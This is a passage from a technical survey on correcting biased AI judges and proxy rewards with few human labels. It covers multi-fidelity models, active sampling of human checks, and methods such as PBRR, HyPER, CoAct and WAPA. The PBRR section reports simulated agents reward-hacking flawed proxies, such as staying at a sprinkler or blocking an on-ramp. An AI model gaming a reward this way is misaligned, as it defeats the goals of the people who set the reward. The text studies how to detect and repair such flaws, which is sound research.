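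| Summaries, AI judge | 1.0 | 65.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |

DIPO always beat pooling, but with the real judge it closed only 13% to 21% of the gap, and sampled IPO beat it in four of the seven rows. The variant DIPO+, which adds a second estimate from human labels alone to DIPO's objective, did better than DIPO everywhere. If both estimates use the same weights, their sum is twice a control variate estimate with $\alpha=\tfrac12$. According to the variance formula, the best coefficient for judges this weak is below 1. The doubling also halves the relative weight of the KL penalty, which may account for some of the gain.

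### When cheap labels cannot replace true ones

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how many expensive labels a developer needs when two cheaper kinds of data are available. In their setting, two AI models guess the true label of every item for free. For a fee, an annotator says which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher fee, the annotator gives the true label, and this also shows which guess was closer.

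Their method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), estimates a quantity from this mixture. It uses an initial batch of true labels to predict how the estimate's variance depends on the probability of buying each kind of label for each item, then chooses the probabilities that minimize the variance within the budget. The final estimate uses the cheaper data as a control variate with a fitted coefficient. With large samples, this coefficient lets PCAL do about as well as spending the whole budget on true labels, or better, even if its predictions are poor.

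PCAL was tested on 5,512 online requests to estimate how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness. It gave shorter confidence intervals than buying only true labels, and its intervals contained the right value about 90% of the time, as intended. The test was easier than real annotation because a formula picked the closer guess, which left out annotators' mistakes. It also didn't involve tuning a language model.

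Two of their theorems are still relevant to preference tuning. If true labels contain relevant information that the cheaper data lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels goes to zero. No number of comparisons can make up for this, because two populations could produce the same cheap data and still differ in their true labels. Chowdhury and colleagues can do without true labels only because they assume a known flip rate, which fixes the relation between the given labels and the true ones.

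The other theorem covers when the paid comparisons are worth buying, if the developer buys labels at random. Let $e_3$ be how much of the variation in the items' contributions to the estimate the free guesses explain, $e_2$ how much the guesses and comparisons explain together, and $e_1$ how much the true labels explain. The best plan includes some comparisons if the cost ratio $w$ satisfies

$$w < \frac{e_2-e_3}{e_1-e_3}$$

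In preference tuning, AI labels could serve as the free guesses, quick human checks as the comparisons, and careful human judgments as the true labels. Quick checks would be worth buying at less than a quarter of the price of a careful judgment if the AI labels explained 20% of the variation, quick checks raised this to 40%, and careful judgments explained all of it.

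## Learning the difference between the proxy and human judgment

Subtracting the measured gap corrects the training loss on average, but it doesn't show which answers the judge overrates. A model that predicts the gap for each answer can show this, and it can also correct scores for answers that no person has labelled. Engineers have built such models since 2000, keeping the fast function and learning only its difference from the slow one.

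### The Kennedy-O'Hagan model

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, wanted to predict a slow simulator's output from a few of its own runs and many runs of a faster version. Their example was an oil reservoir. They wrote the expensive function as a scaled copy of the cheap one plus a difference term:

$$f_{\text{hi}}(x) = \theta\, f_{\text{lo}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

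Here $\theta$ is a constant, and $f_{\text{lo}}$ and $\delta$ are independent Gaussian processes. With more than two simulators, ranked by how much compute they need, each one is a scaled copy of the one below it plus a difference of its own. The model is still in use, for instance in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026).

The model rests on a Markov assumption. Once the designer knows the cheap result at a point, cheap results at other points add nothing to the prediction of the expensive result there:

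$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_{\text{hi}}(x),\, f_{\text{lo}}(x') \,\big|\, f_{\text{lo}}(x)\big) = 0 \quad\text{for all } x' \ne x$$

This fails if the coarse simulation gets the shape of a drag curve right but puts the peak one degree too far to the left. The best predictor of the fine result at 10 degrees is then the coarse result at 9 degrees. It also fails for an AI judge whose scores vary erratically between paraphrases of the same answer, because the average score over the paraphrases would predict a person's opinion better than the answer's own score does.

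*When Bifidelity Meets CoKriging* (2018) describes the fitting in two steps. The designer first fits a Gaussian process to the low-fidelity results. The designer then subtracts $\theta$ times the low-fidelity result from the high-fidelity result at each point that has both, and fits a second Gaussian process to the differences. This is particularly easy if every high-fidelity run has a matching low-fidelity run.

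### When the difference is simpler than the function

Suppose a designer has coarse drag values for five flap settings and can do only three fine runs, at settings 0, 1 and 4. The fine drag is 1.2 times the coarse drag, plus 2, plus the setting number. The designer doesn't know these numbers but assumes that the fine drag is a multiple of the coarse drag plus a straight-line function of the setting. That leaves three unknowns for the three runs to determine, namely the multiplier and the line's intercept and slope.

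| Setting | Coarse drag | Fine drag | Straight line between fine runs | Scaled coarse drag plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14.0 | (run) | (run) |
| 1 | 14 | 19.8 | (run) | (run) |
| 2 | 9 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 19.2 | (run) | (run) |

The fine runs alone miss both the dip at setting 2 and the peak at setting 3. The coarse runs show both, so the fine runs are needed only to estimate a scale factor and a line.

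The saving grows with the number of inputs. If a function changes noticeably over a tenth of each input's range, covering three inputs takes about 1,000 runs. If the difference changes only over half of each range, about eight runs are enough. The size of the difference matters much less, since a single run can reveal a large constant error, while a small error that changes from point to point takes many runs to learn.

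Now suppose the fine drag is 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, with the same coarse values as before. The ups and downs in the coarse results come from the coarse grid and don't appear in the fine results. A straight line through the same three fine runs predicts settings 2 and 3 exactly, at 14 and 15. A designer who fixes $\theta$ at 1 and interpolates the difference instead gets 10 and 18. The difference is harder to learn than the function here because it has to cancel every bump in the coarse results. Estimating $\theta$ from the three runs would solve the problem, because the estimate is $\theta = 0$, which removes the coarse source from the model.

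A single scale can't correct a coarse source that is good at some points and useless at others. *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) lets the scale vary with $x$, and *Multi-fidelity surrogates for mechanics of composites* (2026) reviews models that replace the scaling with a nonlinear function. Both approaches require estimating more from the few high-fidelity runs.

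### Keeping the proxy and correcting it

For a reward, the same model is $r(x,y) = \theta\,g(x,y) + \delta(x,y)$, where $g$ is the proxy reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\theta\,[g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2)] + \delta(x,y_1)-\delta(x,y_2)\big)$$

so the developer can hold $g$ fixed and fit $\theta$ and $\delta$ to human labels.

The judge in the earlier example prefers the longer answer 70% of the time, while people prefer it 40% of the time. If those rates hold for every pair, lowering the longer answer's reward by 1.25 corrects them all. A hundred human labels estimate this correction with a standard error of about 0.2, which puts the corrected rate between roughly 35% and 45%. But if the right correction differs across 50 topics, each topic has only two of those labels, and the standard error rises to 1.4, which is larger than the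 correction itself.

With DPO, a developer might tune on AI labels first, then tune on human labels with the resulting policy as the new reference. This adds the two rewards instead of learning the difference between them. The first stage gives $\tilde\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{g/\beta}$, and the second, with enough human labels, gives a policy proportional to $\tilde\pi\,e^{r/\beta}$, which is the best policy for the reward $g + r$. If the judge's reward $g$ is $r$ plus a bonus for length, the final policy maximizes $2r$ plus that bonus, so the bias is halved relative to $r$ but not removed. To avoid this, the developer can still start the second stage from $\tilde\pi$ but has to keep $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference policy in the loss.

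None of this saves human labels unless something keeps the correction simple. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a short list of features. Their model amounts to

$$r = \theta\,\big(g - \gamma^\top z\big)$$

where $z$ holds measurable properties such as length or the amount of bold text, and $\gamma$ is how much more the judge values each property than people do. They tested six AI judges on rated answers and on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels, the corrected scores predicted human judgments better on average than the judges' raw output. That test left out the features altogether, and fitted only the scale and the cutoffs between ratings. Adding features could help, but most of the improvement came without them.

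In the fitted model, all six judges favoured shorter answers than people did on both datasets, the opposite of the bias in the long-answer example. A developer who assumed the usual bias and subtracted a penalty for length would have moved these judges' scores further from people's. However, Chatbot Arena's users are not careful annotators, and the differences were not significant on technical questions, where the sample was smaller. Omitting a relevant feature from the model can also distort the coefficients of the others.

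### Conditions under which a proxy reduces the human labels needed

In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) build the correction into the policy instead of adding it to the reward. They compare a true policy $\pi^\dagger$, the best one for the human reward, with a proxy policy $\tilde\pi$, the best one for the proxy reward. Their running example is an experienced doctor and a student doctor who sees the same patients. They give four conditions under which a small adapter can turn the proxy policy into the true one.

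To test the conditions on an AI judge, suppose the judge's reward is the human reward plus a fixed bonus $b$ per word. The proxy policy is then the true policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{b\,\text{length}/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

The *shared level sets* condition requires that two prompts get the same distribution of answers from the true policy exactly when they get the same distribution from the proxy policy. In the medical example, the student sorts patients into the same groups as the experienced doctor, even if the student prescribes the wrong treatment. A fixed length bonus of any size meets this condition because it reweights answers the same way for every prompt and the developer could reverse the reweighting.

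A judge that misses details can produce a proxy policy that loses distinctions the adapter needs. For example, the judge might favour the same long, general answer to "Can I take ibuprofen?" whether or not the user mentions kidney disease. If the proxy policy then treats the two prompts alike, the adapter receives the same input for both and can't tell them apart.

*Image inclusion* requires that every distribution of answers the true policy gives to some prompt is also one the proxy policy gives to some prompt, possibly a different one. The student must be able to give every piece of good advice, even if sometimes to the wrong patient. The length bonus breaks this condition. In any finite set of prompts, there is a prompt to which the true policy gives its shortest answers on average, and the proxy policy's average answer is longer than that on every prompt. Including prompts that ask for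 one-word answers would make the violation smaller in practice.

*Finite-dimensional encoding.* A small number $D$ of coordinates must be enough to describe all the proxy policy's answer distributions, and small changes in the coordinates must correspond to small changes in the distribution. The length bonus does not affect whether this condition holds. The condition is more plausible for a narrow task such as medical advice than for a general chatbot.

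*Lipschitz continuity* requires that if the proxy policy's answer distributions for two prompts are similar, the true policy's distributions for them are not very different. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by the largest gap in log-probability on any answer. By that measure, removing a fixed length bonus can at most double the distance, so the condition holds. It holds only weakly for a judge whose scores barely change with the kidney disease, because a slight change in the proxy policy then corresponds to a large change in the true policy.

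If all four conditions hold, the developer can train in two stages. DPO on plentiful AI labels trains an encoder that turns a prompt into a point with few coordinates and a decoder that turns the point into a distribution of answers. The developer then freezes both and uses human labels to train only an adapter that moves the points. The number of human labels that suffices for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as

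$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{c\,L\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the adapter can change its output and $c$ collects other constants. Without the proxy, the corresponding formula has $D'$ in place of $D$, the dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts, which is much larger.

The formula isn't a practical way to decide how many labels to buy. With $D=5$, an error of 0.1 and every constant in the theorem that depends on the problem set to 1, it gives about $10^{20}$. A judge that makes $L$ ten times larger raises that by a factor of 100,000. Both formulas give upper limits on the number of labels needed, so the gap between them doesn't prove that learning without the proxy takes more labels. The proof assumes that the first stage finds the encoder and decoder exactly, and the 2024 version has no experiments. The conditions are more useful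 for choosing a proxy, since they imply that a judge with a crude but consistent bias is easier to correct than one that overlooks what the user said.

### Repairing a reward from preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested the additive correction in simulated control tasks. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts from a reward that someone wrote by hand and a reference policy that may be mediocre. Each round has four steps:

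1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record $k$ runs of that policy and $k$ runs of the reference policy.
3. Collect a preference for each of the $k^2$ pairs with one run from each policy.
4. Refit the correction $\delta$ to all preferences so far and add it to the original proxy.

The loss for the last step has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}}+\delta) + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{proxy agrees}}{\text{mean}}\big[\delta(\tau_w)^2+\delta(\tau_l)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{proxy disagrees}}{\text{mean}}\big[\delta(\tau_w)^2\big]$$

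Here $\tau_w$ is the preferred run, $\tau_l$ is the rejected one, and $\delta(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalizes corrections to pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. The third penalizes raising the preferred run's reward when the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, so the correction mostly lowers the rejected run's reward. This suits a proxy that errs by overrating runs, such as a judge with a length bonus. Both penalties fade as labels accumulate.

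| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Resulting behaviour | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost | Strict lockdowns even at low infection rates | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Merging onto a highway | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
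| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent is at the sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR clearly outperformed every alternative on three of the tasks, including learning a reward from preferences alone. It used 722 preferences on the tomato task, 3,042 on the insulin task and 12,482 on the pandemic task. On the highway task it only matched learning from preferences alone. These are large numbers for a method meant to save labels, and all the preferences came from a program that knew the true reward. But the pairs overlap heavily, since the 6,241 pandemic preferences in each round come from only 158 runs, so a smaller sample of pairs might have worked nearly as well.

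Adding a learned correction to the proxy was not enough by itself. One alternative did this but compared runs of the current policy only with each other. In the tomato task, all of those runs headed for the sprinkler, and the preferred ones passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the policy never explored the rest of the grid. PBRR without its two penalties also failed, because it raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did. In preference tuning, the equivalent precaution is to have people compare the tuned policy's answers with the reference policy's.

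A nearly correct proxy can reduce the number of preferences needed. In an example with $n$ options, the proxy overrates one and ranks the truly best one second. PBRR compares the overrated option with the reference policy's choice, lowers its reward, and finds the best option after one preference. Comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ preferences on average to reach the overrated option. But PBRR can also stop too early. If its policy beats the reference policy and the proxy's rankings match every preference collected, it makes no further repairs, even if the proxy underrates a better option.

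The regret guarantee covers a version that avoids this. Regret is the total true reward lost over $T$ rounds by not using the best policy. This version compares the current policy with the reference policy only if that comparison is within a factor $C_1 \ge 1$ of the most informative one available, and otherwise makes the most informative one. If the true reward of a run is linear in $d$ known features, and the rules of the environment are known, then with high probability

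$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tilde O\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \kappa\sqrt{d} + BW\sqrt{d}\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big)$$

where $W$ and $B$ bound the sizes of the weights and features, $\lambda$ is a regularization constant, and $\kappa$ is large when some preferences are nearly certain. Four times as many rounds double the total regret, so the average per round halves.

This bound matches, up to constants, the bound for an earlier method without a proxy, and it does not improve when the proxy is good, so it gives no theoretical reason to expect fewer labels. It also doesn't cover the experiments, which always compared the current policy with the reference policy. For that version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences on every possible pair of runs. In preference tuning,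 the result would mean only that tuning had not made the model worse.

### Scores and preferences in one Gaussian process

Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, apply the Kennedy-O'Hagan model when the cheap source gives numbers and people give only comparisons. They fit a Gaussian process $g$ to the numerical scores, set the human reward to $g + \delta$, and fit a second Gaussian process for $\delta$ to the comparisons. The probability that a person prefers setting $i$ to setting $j$ is

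$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta_i + \mathbb{E}[g_i] - \delta_j - \mathbb{E}[g_j]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[g_i - g_j] + 2\eta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\eta$ measures how inconsistent the person is. Where the scores leave $g$ uncertain, the denominator grows and the predicted preference moves towards 50%.

They leave out the scale $\theta$ because comparisons don't determine a reward's units. Doubling $g$, $\delta$ and $\eta$ together changes no probability, so any positive scale can be set to 1 if $\eta$ is free to adjust. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the size of the noise, so a developer who uses it should keep $\theta$. Without $\theta$, there is also no way to set the proxy's scale to zero, so a useless proxy stays in the model and $\delta$ has to cancel it point by point, as in the second flap example.

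They tested the method by tuning five settings of a self-driving car's planner, which control how strongly it avoids hard acceleration, braking, cornering and jerky motion. The proxy score was how typical a simulated drive was according to a model of many human drivers. A simulated passenger, based on one driver, supplied the preferences. After 100 proxy evaluations and no preferences, the method had found settings as good as those a preference-only search found after 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives.

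That saving came from the proxy's score alone, before there was any difference to learn. The proxy was also bound to be good, since both it and the passenger were Gaussian processes fitted to human driving. A second joint model provides a more informative comparison. It estimates the correlation between the two sources from the data instead of treating one as a correction of the other. It also beat the search with preferences alone, but its results over five trials were worse and less consistent than those of the difference model. Theiner and colleagues suspect that it had too few comparisons to estimate the correlation reliably.

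## Choosing which comparisons a human should judge

Most of the corrections described so far depend on human labels for a random sample of comparisons, and many of those labels only confirm what the AI judge already got right. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and can afford about 1,000 human labels. If an AI label costs 1% as much as a human label, AI labels for all 10,000 comparisons cost as much as 100 human labels. The developer can therefore collect the AI labels first and then decide which comparisons a person should also judge. The best choice depends on whether the labels are for measuring a policy or training one.

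### Sampling in proportion to the judge's error

For measurement, the best rule is the one that Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted to include prices, with the chance of a human check proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, had derived it for a fixed budget of human labels. Comparison $i$ goes to a person with probability $p_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With $h$ for the human label and $g$ for the judge's score, the estimate of the average human label is

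$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{p_i}(h_i - g_i)\right]$$

If a comparison has a 5% chance of a human check, the gap between human and judge is multiplied by 20 when the check happens and by 0 otherwise. The factor $\xi_i/p_i$ therefore averages 1 and the bracket averages $h_i$, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every comparison has some chance of a check.

The sampling rule does affect the variance. Let $e^2(x)$ be the expected squared gap between human and judge on comparison $x$. Then

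$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_h^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[e^2(x)\left(\frac{1}{p(x)} - 1\right)\right]\right)$$

The developer wants to make the average of $e^2/p$ small while keeping the average of $p$ at the affordable share $b$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget, this means minimizing $e^2/p + \lambda p$ for each comparison. The derivative, $-e^2/p^2 + \lambda$, is zero at $p = e/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so

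$$p(x) = b\,\frac{e(x)}{\mathbb{E}[e(x)]}$$

as long as this doesn't exceed 1.

Suppose the judge errs on 4% of the comparisons in an easy half of the data and 36% in a hard half. An error has a squared gap of 1, so $e$ is the square root of the error rate, 0.2 in the easy half and 0.6 in the hard half. Hard comparisons have nine times as many errors but should go to people only three times as often, 15% of the time against 5%. For a win rate near 50%, and ignoring the price of the AI labels, the variance is 34% lower than with 1,000 human labels alone. Having people check a random tenth instead would lower it by 18%. If the judge gives calibrated probabilities instead of bare verdicts, the reductions are 50% and 42%, so choosing which comparisons people check helps less.

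The same reasoning works for a training loss. In the corrected DPO loss, a disagreement between person and judge changes the gradient by $(g-h)\nabla m$, where $m$ is the policy's margin. To keep the gradient's variance low, the chance of a human check should be proportional to $e$ times the length of $\nabla m$. Checks then go to comparisons where the judge is likely to be wrong and where the label would change the policy most. (The confidence intervals in *Active Statistical Inference* require a convex loss, which DPO doesn't have for a neural network, but the reweighted loss is still unbiased for any fixed policy.)

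### When the judge is confidently wrong

Nobody knows $e(x)$ in advance. For yes-or-no labels, the usual substitute is the judge's own uncertainty, $u = 2\min(g, 1-g)$, which is 1 when the judge is evenly split and near 0 when it is confident. Suppose $u$ averages 0.2, and the judge is wrong on 100 of the 10,000 comparisons while reporting 99.9% confidence. With a budget to check 10% of comparisons, sampling in proportion to $u$ gives each of those errors a 1-in-1,000 chance of a human check. About 90% of the time, the human checks include none of them, and the estimate looks precise while missing all 100. Otherwise the checks usually include one, which counts 1,000 times and moves the estimate by 10 percentage points. The estimate is still unbiased, but these errors alone contribute about four times the variance of an estimate from 1,000 human labels without any judge.

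Automated judges do report high confidence when they are wrong. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a Gemma model's confidence in pairwise judgments of search relevance averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Sampling verdicts for human review in proportion to the model's uncertainty would make a wrong verdict only about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as a correct one. Consulting more models may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), another judge made 84 confident errors, and the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

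Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the rule with uniform sampling. If half the budget goes to uniform sampling, every comparison has at least a 5% chance of being checked, and the variance from the 100 confident errors falls to less than a tenth of the variance of 1,000 human labels. In the example with easy and hard halves, the mixture keeps almost three quarters of the rule's improvement over random checks.

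Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose the mixture of uniform sampling and sampling by uncertainty. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a model that predicted each person's answer from demographics. They had trained the model on little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and sampling by uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling. Their mixture beat both. They prove that the mixture is never worse than either method, but only if the sample is large and the developer can estimate the model's errors accurately. Because that estimate may be wrong, they also allow for a worst-case mistake in it. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn a smooth function that turns uncertainty scores into labelling probabilities.

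Another approach is to accept the judge's verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold. *SCOPE* (2026) runs the judge on each pair in both orders, combines the results, and sets the threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen level. The guarantee requires new comparisons to be exchangeable with those used to set the threshold (roughly, that they come from the same source). It also limits only the error rate, so the remaining errors could still all favour the longer answer.

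Better uncertainty estimates would help a lot. When Angelopoulos and colleagues gave their sampling rule the judge's true errors, it often did much better than when it used the judge's own uncertainty, even on datasets where varying the sampling rate had barely helped.

### Which human labels teach a reward model most

A comparison can be useful for training even if the judge would get it right. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, leave the AI judge out and ask which human labels would tell a reward model most about its own parameters. They treat the reward as a linear function of the features $\phi$ in the network's last layer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a batch of comparisons is the Fisher information matrix

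$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,d_i d_i^\top, \qquad d_i = \phi(x_i,y_{i,1}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i,2})$$

where $q_i$ is the reward model's predicted chance that the first answer wins. Their rule, D-optimal design, picks the batch with the largest determinant. They approximate the search because there are too many possible batches to try.

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure, so a human label adds little information when the model is already confident. Two nearly identical answers are also an even match, but their $d_i$ is almost zero, so a rule that picks the most uncertain comparisons can waste labels on them. With a single feature, the most informative comparison is one where the model gives the better answer a 92% chance of being preferred. A comparison that differs along a new direction increases the determinant more than a repeat of one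 already in the batch.

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing comparisons on two datasets, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design rules performed best and most consistently. A newer rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has a bound on the number of labels it needs. The main term of that bound is near the theoretical minimum when rewards are bounded.

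Picking evenly matched pairs does work when the items share no features. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the ranking of 100 items, each with its own hidden score. Each comparison then involves two separate unknowns, and $q(1-q)$ is a reasonable guide to how informative it is. Their best method paired items this way in a tournament and used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better. But such a ranking doesn't predict how good new answers are, which is the purpose of a reward model.

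### From training a proxy to mixing the labels

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, compared using a small labelling budget directly with using it to train a proxy. The budget was about 1,700 queries to a GPT model, which served as the expert. They had the expert score some of the policy's own answers, trained a small evaluator on those scores, and used it to label about 15,000 pairs for DPO. The resulting Llama-2 7B policy gained over one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and on one version of MMLU. Using the expert's scores directly gained less than 0.1 points.

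More queries didn't always help. With randomly chosen queries, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1.42 points at 1,200 queries to 0.86 at 4,800, although the evaluator's accuracy on held-out data kept rising. Chen and colleagues suspect overoptimization of the evaluator. But the differences between runs were about as large as the decline, so the evidence is weak.

Since then, cheap general-purpose judges have made it less necessary to train a custom one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the hate speech study that supplied some of the earlier prices, 25,000 AI labels cost 29 dollars and 530 carefully chosen human labels cost 44 dollars. Classifiers trained on the AI labels were better in three of four cases and about as good in the fourth. If the judge is good enough, doing without human labels may save more money than choosing them carefully.

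In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept both kinds of label and learned where the human ones help. Their router, HyPER, evaluates whole mixes of labels rather than estimating the judge's error on each comparison. It describes a possible mix by counting how many of the comparisons sent to people have certain properties, such as a long prompt or two similar answers. A quadratic regression uses these counts to predict how well a reward model trained on the mix would score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. HyPER then simulates many mixes and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

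To fit the regression, the researchers built MultiPref, a dataset of just over 10,000 comparisons with labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4. The best mix of human and AI labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than either alone. According to a blog post on the project, *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), using human labels for about 37% of the comparisons gave better results than using them for all of MultiPref. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model.

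The fully human-labelled dataset was not the best one, although it should have been if human labels were always more accurate. GPT-4's labels were evidently more useful on some comparisons, at least for scoring well on RewardBench. A rule that sends people every comparison where they would probably disagree with GPT-4 would have replaced some of these more useful labels with human ones.

HyPER also reduces human labeling only on later datasets, because fitting its regression required human labels for all of MultiPref. The method did work on other preference datasets. But RewardBench was both the regression's target and the main test, and in best-of-$n$ selection, reward models trained on the mix did only 2% to 3% better. These tests don't show whether a policy trained on the mix would also be better.

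### Verifying a model's own labels

CoAct, a method that Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) designed for reasoning problems, does train policies. In each round, the policy writes eight solutions to a problem. The solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred one and the solution with the rarest answer the rejected one. If the most common answer appears often enough, the pair can go into training without a check. (Thresholds of four or five out of eight worked best.)

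A verifier checks 300 pairs per round. Some are the pairs with the least agreement among the eight solutions. The others, meant to catch confident errors, are high-agreement pairs whose problems are farthest from those the policy is known to have solved, as measured in the network's internal representations. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the preference was wrong in 83% of the pairs chosen this way in the last round. When the least consistent high-agreement pairs were chosen instead, the preference was wrong in 70%. Distance from verified cases is therefore a useful second signal when a model's confidence is unreliable.

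Four rounds of CoAct raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% for the best competing selection rule and 34.6% for random selection. With Qwen3 4B, which started at 88%, CoAct and random selection finished within about 1.3 points of each other.

CoAct outperforms competing methods mostly because it also trains on unverified pairs, which those methods discard. Its rule for choosing which pairs to verify doesn't explain the lead. When Xu and colleagues removed the unverified pairs and the extra problems the policy had written for itself, leaving only the selection rule, the Llama model scored 36.4% on GSM8K. This was below the best competing rule, as were its scores on the other two problem sets.

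No people took part; GPT-5 acted as the verifier and was given the correct answers. The method also needs final answers it can count, so it can't tell which of two condolence letters is better. *RLTHF* (2025) handles open-ended answers by training a reward model on AI labels and sending people the comparisons where the reward model's scores suggest a labelling mistake. This should catch labels that don't fit the AI labeller's usual pattern, but not a bias that runs through all of its labels, because the reward model learns that bias too.

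### Whose preferences to ask about

These rules treat human judgment as a single source, although people want different things. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a model that predicts the preferences of many different people from short profiles. The predictions are better for some people than for others, so the budget also has to be divided between people. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), gives each person $i$ a utility $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for that person's preferences. A human label removes the error on one comparison, and its value is roughly proportional to

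$$s \cdot v_i \cdot (U_i + 0.5)^{-k}$$

where $s$ is the expected squared error on that comparison, $v_i$ is a priority that the developer assigns to the person, and $k$ controls how much extra weight badly represented people get. With $k=0$ there is none. At $k=6$, the value in their main tests, a label for someone with a utility of 0.75 is worth about twice as much as an equally informative label for someone at 0.90.

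To estimate $s$, WAPA asks three other language models and treats their average prediction $\mu$ as the true chance of a preference:

$$s = \mu(1-g)^2 + (1-\mu)g^2$$

If the judge outputs 0.9 and the other models average 0.5, $s$ is 0.41. If the judge also outputs 0.5, $s$ is only 0.25. WAPA therefore gives comparisons where the judge is confident and the other models disagree priority for human review over those where the judge is unsure. When all the models confidently make the same error, $s$ is small and the error goes unchecked.

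Ding and colleagues obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons and trained policies with DPO on the mixture. WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement possible with true labels for every comparison, against 40% to 49% for choosing by the judge's uncertainty. The whole improvement was small, however, and WAPA led the best competing method by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point utility scale. When 13 people ranked a small sample of written answers by how well they suited the profile, WAPA's average rank matched that of the policy trained with all true labels, but that policy ranked first more often, 38% of the time against 27%. The preferences in the training tests were synthetic, so the tests don't show how well the other models' predictions stand in for real people's judgments.

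Choosing whom to favour affected the labels a lot but the policy very little. Doubling the priority of a tenth of the people, with $k=0$, gave them over a third of the budget and raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 points. But in the two datasets where Ding and colleagues trained policies under four priority settings, no measure of utility varied by more than 0.13 points for the people in the training data. Choosing informative comparisons mattered more than choosing between people, perhaps because the policy applies what it learns from one person to others.

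### What the search rules have that these lack

The multi-fidelity search rules choose each query by its expected value per unit of resources used, and the same idea applies to human judgments. When some comparisons take longer to judge than others, the estimation rule becomes $p(x) \propto e(x)/\sqrt{c(x)}$, where $c(x)$ is the time needed to judge $x$. For the same $e(x)$, a comparison that takes four times as long should go to people half as often.

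*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) chooses between kinds of question by their value per cost. It can run a simulation, ask which of two designs is better, or ask how much one design would have to change to be as good as the other. On an easy test problem, 80% of the questions were simple comparisons, while on a hard one the share of the more demanding questions rose to 35%. The human answers were simulated, and the method could calculate the value of an answer because it had a noise model for each kind of question.

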